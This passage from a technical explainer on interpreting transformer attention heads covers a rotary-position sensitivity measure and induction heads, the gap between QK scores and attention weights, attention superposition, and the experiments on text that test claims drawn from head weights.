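
ρ = the average of ‖W_Q^T [R(−n) − I] W_K‖² / ‖W_QK‖² over n = 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to the context length

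The numerator is the squared size of the change that rotary positions make to W_QK when the attended token is n positions back. Rescaling W_Q or W_K does not change ρ, and neither do the changes of head coordinates that RoPE allows. The softmax shift can change ρ without changing attention, though Bento expects weight decay to limit this.

In the running example, if the one plane turns by 90 degrees per token, the squared relative change is 2.56 at distance 1, 4 at distance 2 and 0 at distance 4, where the plane has completed a full turn. For a context of four tokens, ρ is the average of these values, 2.19. A context of 4,096 tokens adds ten distances, all multiples of four, where the change is also 0, so ρ falls to 0.50 with the same weights. Real frequencies don't match the distances this exactly, but values of ρ for different context lengths still aren't directly comparable.

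Bento compared ρ with an induction score measured on repeated random sequences. The table gives the rank correlation across heads, and the part of the ρ ranking that contains the ten strongest induction heads:

| Model | Rank correlation | The ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
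| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

The negative correlations support the idea that induction heads depend less on rotary positions than most heads do, but ρ is not a precise detector of induction heads. An analyst using ρ alone to find the ten strongest induction heads in Mistral-7B would have to examine about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads.

### Is a low ρ necessary for induction?

Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The claim that it is not sufficient is well founded. A head whose scores do not depend on distance might match something other than repeated tokens, and its W_OV might not copy. Induction also needs an earlier head to supply information about the preceding token.

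The evidence for necessity is weaker. A correlation can't establish it, and Bento sets no threshold for a "low" ρ in advance. The range that contains the top ten heads varies from 7% to 30% between models, and these figures don't cover weaker induction heads.

A head could also perform induction with a high ρ, because ρ counts all directions of the residual stream equally. Suppose a head has one plane that turns very slowly and matches repeated tokens, and another that turns quickly and contributes three times as much to the Frobenius norm of W_QK, but only in directions that inputs never occupy. Suppose also that the rows of W_Q are perpendicular to each other, as are those of W_K, that the two rows for each plane are equally long, and that the sampled angles of the fast plane are evenly spread. Then ρ is about 1.8, close to the value of about 2 for a head with only fast planes, even though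 this head's scores on real inputs barely depend on distance. Weight decay makes such an extreme case unlikely, but a milder version could occur in a trained model.

Bento describes ρ as a measure of a head's capacity to respond to position, not its use of position on a given text. A head with a high ρ may ignore position on the inputs it receives. If ρ is exactly zero, the scores cannot vary with distance across the sampled distances, whatever the input. A head with full-rank W_Q and W_K always has a positive ρ, because the fastest plane turns by one radian at distance 1. A small ρ limits how much the scores can change for residual vectors of a given length, but the change may still be large enough to matter.

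A head with a ρ of zero could still use word order. An induction head, for example, uses order to attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. It gets this order information from the earlier head through the residual stream, while ρ measures only the induction head's own rotations.

Bento also tried to use ρ to extend a model's context with YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts. The trial applied YaRN either to every head in Mistral-7B or only to the half with the highest ρ, with these perplexities:

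| Heads changed | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| The half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing half of the heads did less harm than changing all of them, but both versions were much worse than the original model. The test stayed within the length that Mistral-7B already supports, so it could not show a benefit for longer texts. It also did not compare the chosen half with a random half, so changing fewer heads might have reduced the damage regardless of how Bento selected them.

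### From scores to attention

The largest entries in a table of token-to-token scores do not necessarily correspond to the largest attention weights, because scores from different attending tokens, as noted earlier, are not comparable. Suppose that, after division by √d_head, "the" scores 8 against each of three tokens, while "Aunt" scores 3 against "Sally" and 0 against two others. "The" has the largest scores but gives each token a weight of only 0.33, while "Aunt" gives "Sally" a weight of 0.91.

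Some tables by Elhage and colleagues fix an attended token and rank the attending tokens by score. These rankings can suggest examples to test, but they don't show which attending token gives the most attention, because they compare scores from different queries.

The softmax makes a token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If "Sally" scores 3 for the query "Aunt" and two other tokens score 0, the weight on "Sally" is 0.91. With 200 such tokens, the weight drops to 0.09, although the score for "Sally" is still 3. An analyst therefore can't determine from W_QK alone how strongly "Aunt" will attend to "Sally" in a particular text.

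A head may also attend strongly to a token but move little information from it. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing matches, and that the value vector there is small. They therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector to see how much the head moved from each position.

### Unwanted combinations

A head's attention to a token scales that token's effect on the output, but the effect itself depends only on the attended token. Apart from this scaling, the head can't vary the effect for different attending tokens, as Elhage and colleagues show with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

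Suppose that "in" and "at" both give "keep" half of their attention, and that W_OV would add 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" under full attention. The head then adds the following amounts:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2 | 2 |
| "at" | 2 | 2 |

The head promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as much as the real phrases, "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A table with rows for "in" and "at", columns for "mind" and "bay", and scores of 2 for the real phrases and 0 elsewhere has rank 2, but one head attending to one token can produce only a table of rank 1. Two heads could produce the rank-2 table if one handled "in" and "mind" and the other handled "at" and "bay".

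Elhage and colleagues found many such unwanted combinations in their one-layer models and call them bugs, though they think the trade-off probably helps the model overall. A large W_OV entry from "keep" to "bay" therefore doesn't mean the model predicts "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". In larger models, other components may partly hide these combinations.

### Heads that duplicate or cancel one another

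A small entry can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already attends to the same token and does the same job. The model as a whole may then respond strongly to the pair even though this head doesn't.

One head can also cancel another's output. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small model from Anthropic that learned patterns like "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. One head promoted an answer based on the current token, and a second head subtracted that contribution unless the earlier token was the one common to all the patterns. Someone who read only the first head's matrices would expect predictions that the two heads together don't make.

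### Functions spread over several heads

A single attention behaviour may be spread over several heads, a possibility Anthropic researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer language model. They trained a separate network to reproduce an attention layer using 100,000 features, each moving information with its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often used nearly the same mixture.

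The researchers then restricted each feature to one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

A second experiment tested for functions spread over layers. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about twice as many active features as one trained on both layers together.

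These results suggest that a head is often the wrong unit for describing a function, but they are not conclusive. A network that can mix heads is more flexible than one that can't, so some improvement would be likely even without attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

They also tried to reproduce attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, with each pair contributing a rank-1 matrix of scores. About a thousand features for induction made nearly all of the useful contribution, and the network could not closely match the original patterns with only a few active features. They suspected that rank-1 matches were too simple and moved on to features of higher rank. This result suggests that a short list of singular pairs may not explain every head.

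*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* discusses the same difficulty for networks in general. Weights are attractive to study because they describe one unit's direct effect on another in every context. But a weight between two neurons has no single meaning, because each neuron can contribute to several features, depending on the context.

One head can have several functions. Luger and colleagues studied an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring line width. The head attends from one line break to a previous one, as expected, but also from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers treated these clusters only as a hint, because directions of high variance need not affect attention.

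### Checks on text

Each kind of claim from the weights needs its own test on text:

| Claim from the weights | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The head copies | How much it raises the logit of an attended token relative to other tokens, at the positions where it actually attends |
| The head performs induction | Its attention on repeated random tokens, with and without the earlier head's output, and the earlier head's own attention pattern |
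| The head responds to position | How much the score between two recorded residual vectors changes when only their distance changes |
| The head links two features | Its attention after changing one of the features and leaving the rest of the text alone |
| An earlier head directs a later one | The later head's attention after removing the earlier head's output from its input only |
| The head is responsible for a behaviour | The model's answers after removing the head alone, and after also removing heads that might replace it |

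ACC++ and contrastive covariance can suggest which features and earlier heads to test. The position test weights each direction by how much real inputs occupy it, so unlike ρ, it can measure use.

Controlled changes to the input can reveal limits that are not apparent from a head's weights or from individual examples. For the head that joins the two parts of a year, Luger and colleagues found matching features that seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

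They used a similar method on a head that seemed to link places with people and other places. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. Changing the coordinates used for the head's queries and keys can change the size of the first number but not its negative sign.

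In one text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had written features about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. This fits the rule that the head avoids matching a country with itself, but many of the texts that activate it most strongly don't clearly follow that rule.

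A test built around one hypothesis can miss a head's other functions, so it helps to sample widely first. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 training samples. They sorted these predictions by pattern, such as induction or matching brackets. For one head, bracket matching in a broad sense accounted for 98% of the predictions. For another head with the same label, automatic rules recognised this pattern in only 23.4%, and the researchers had to inspect the rest by hand.
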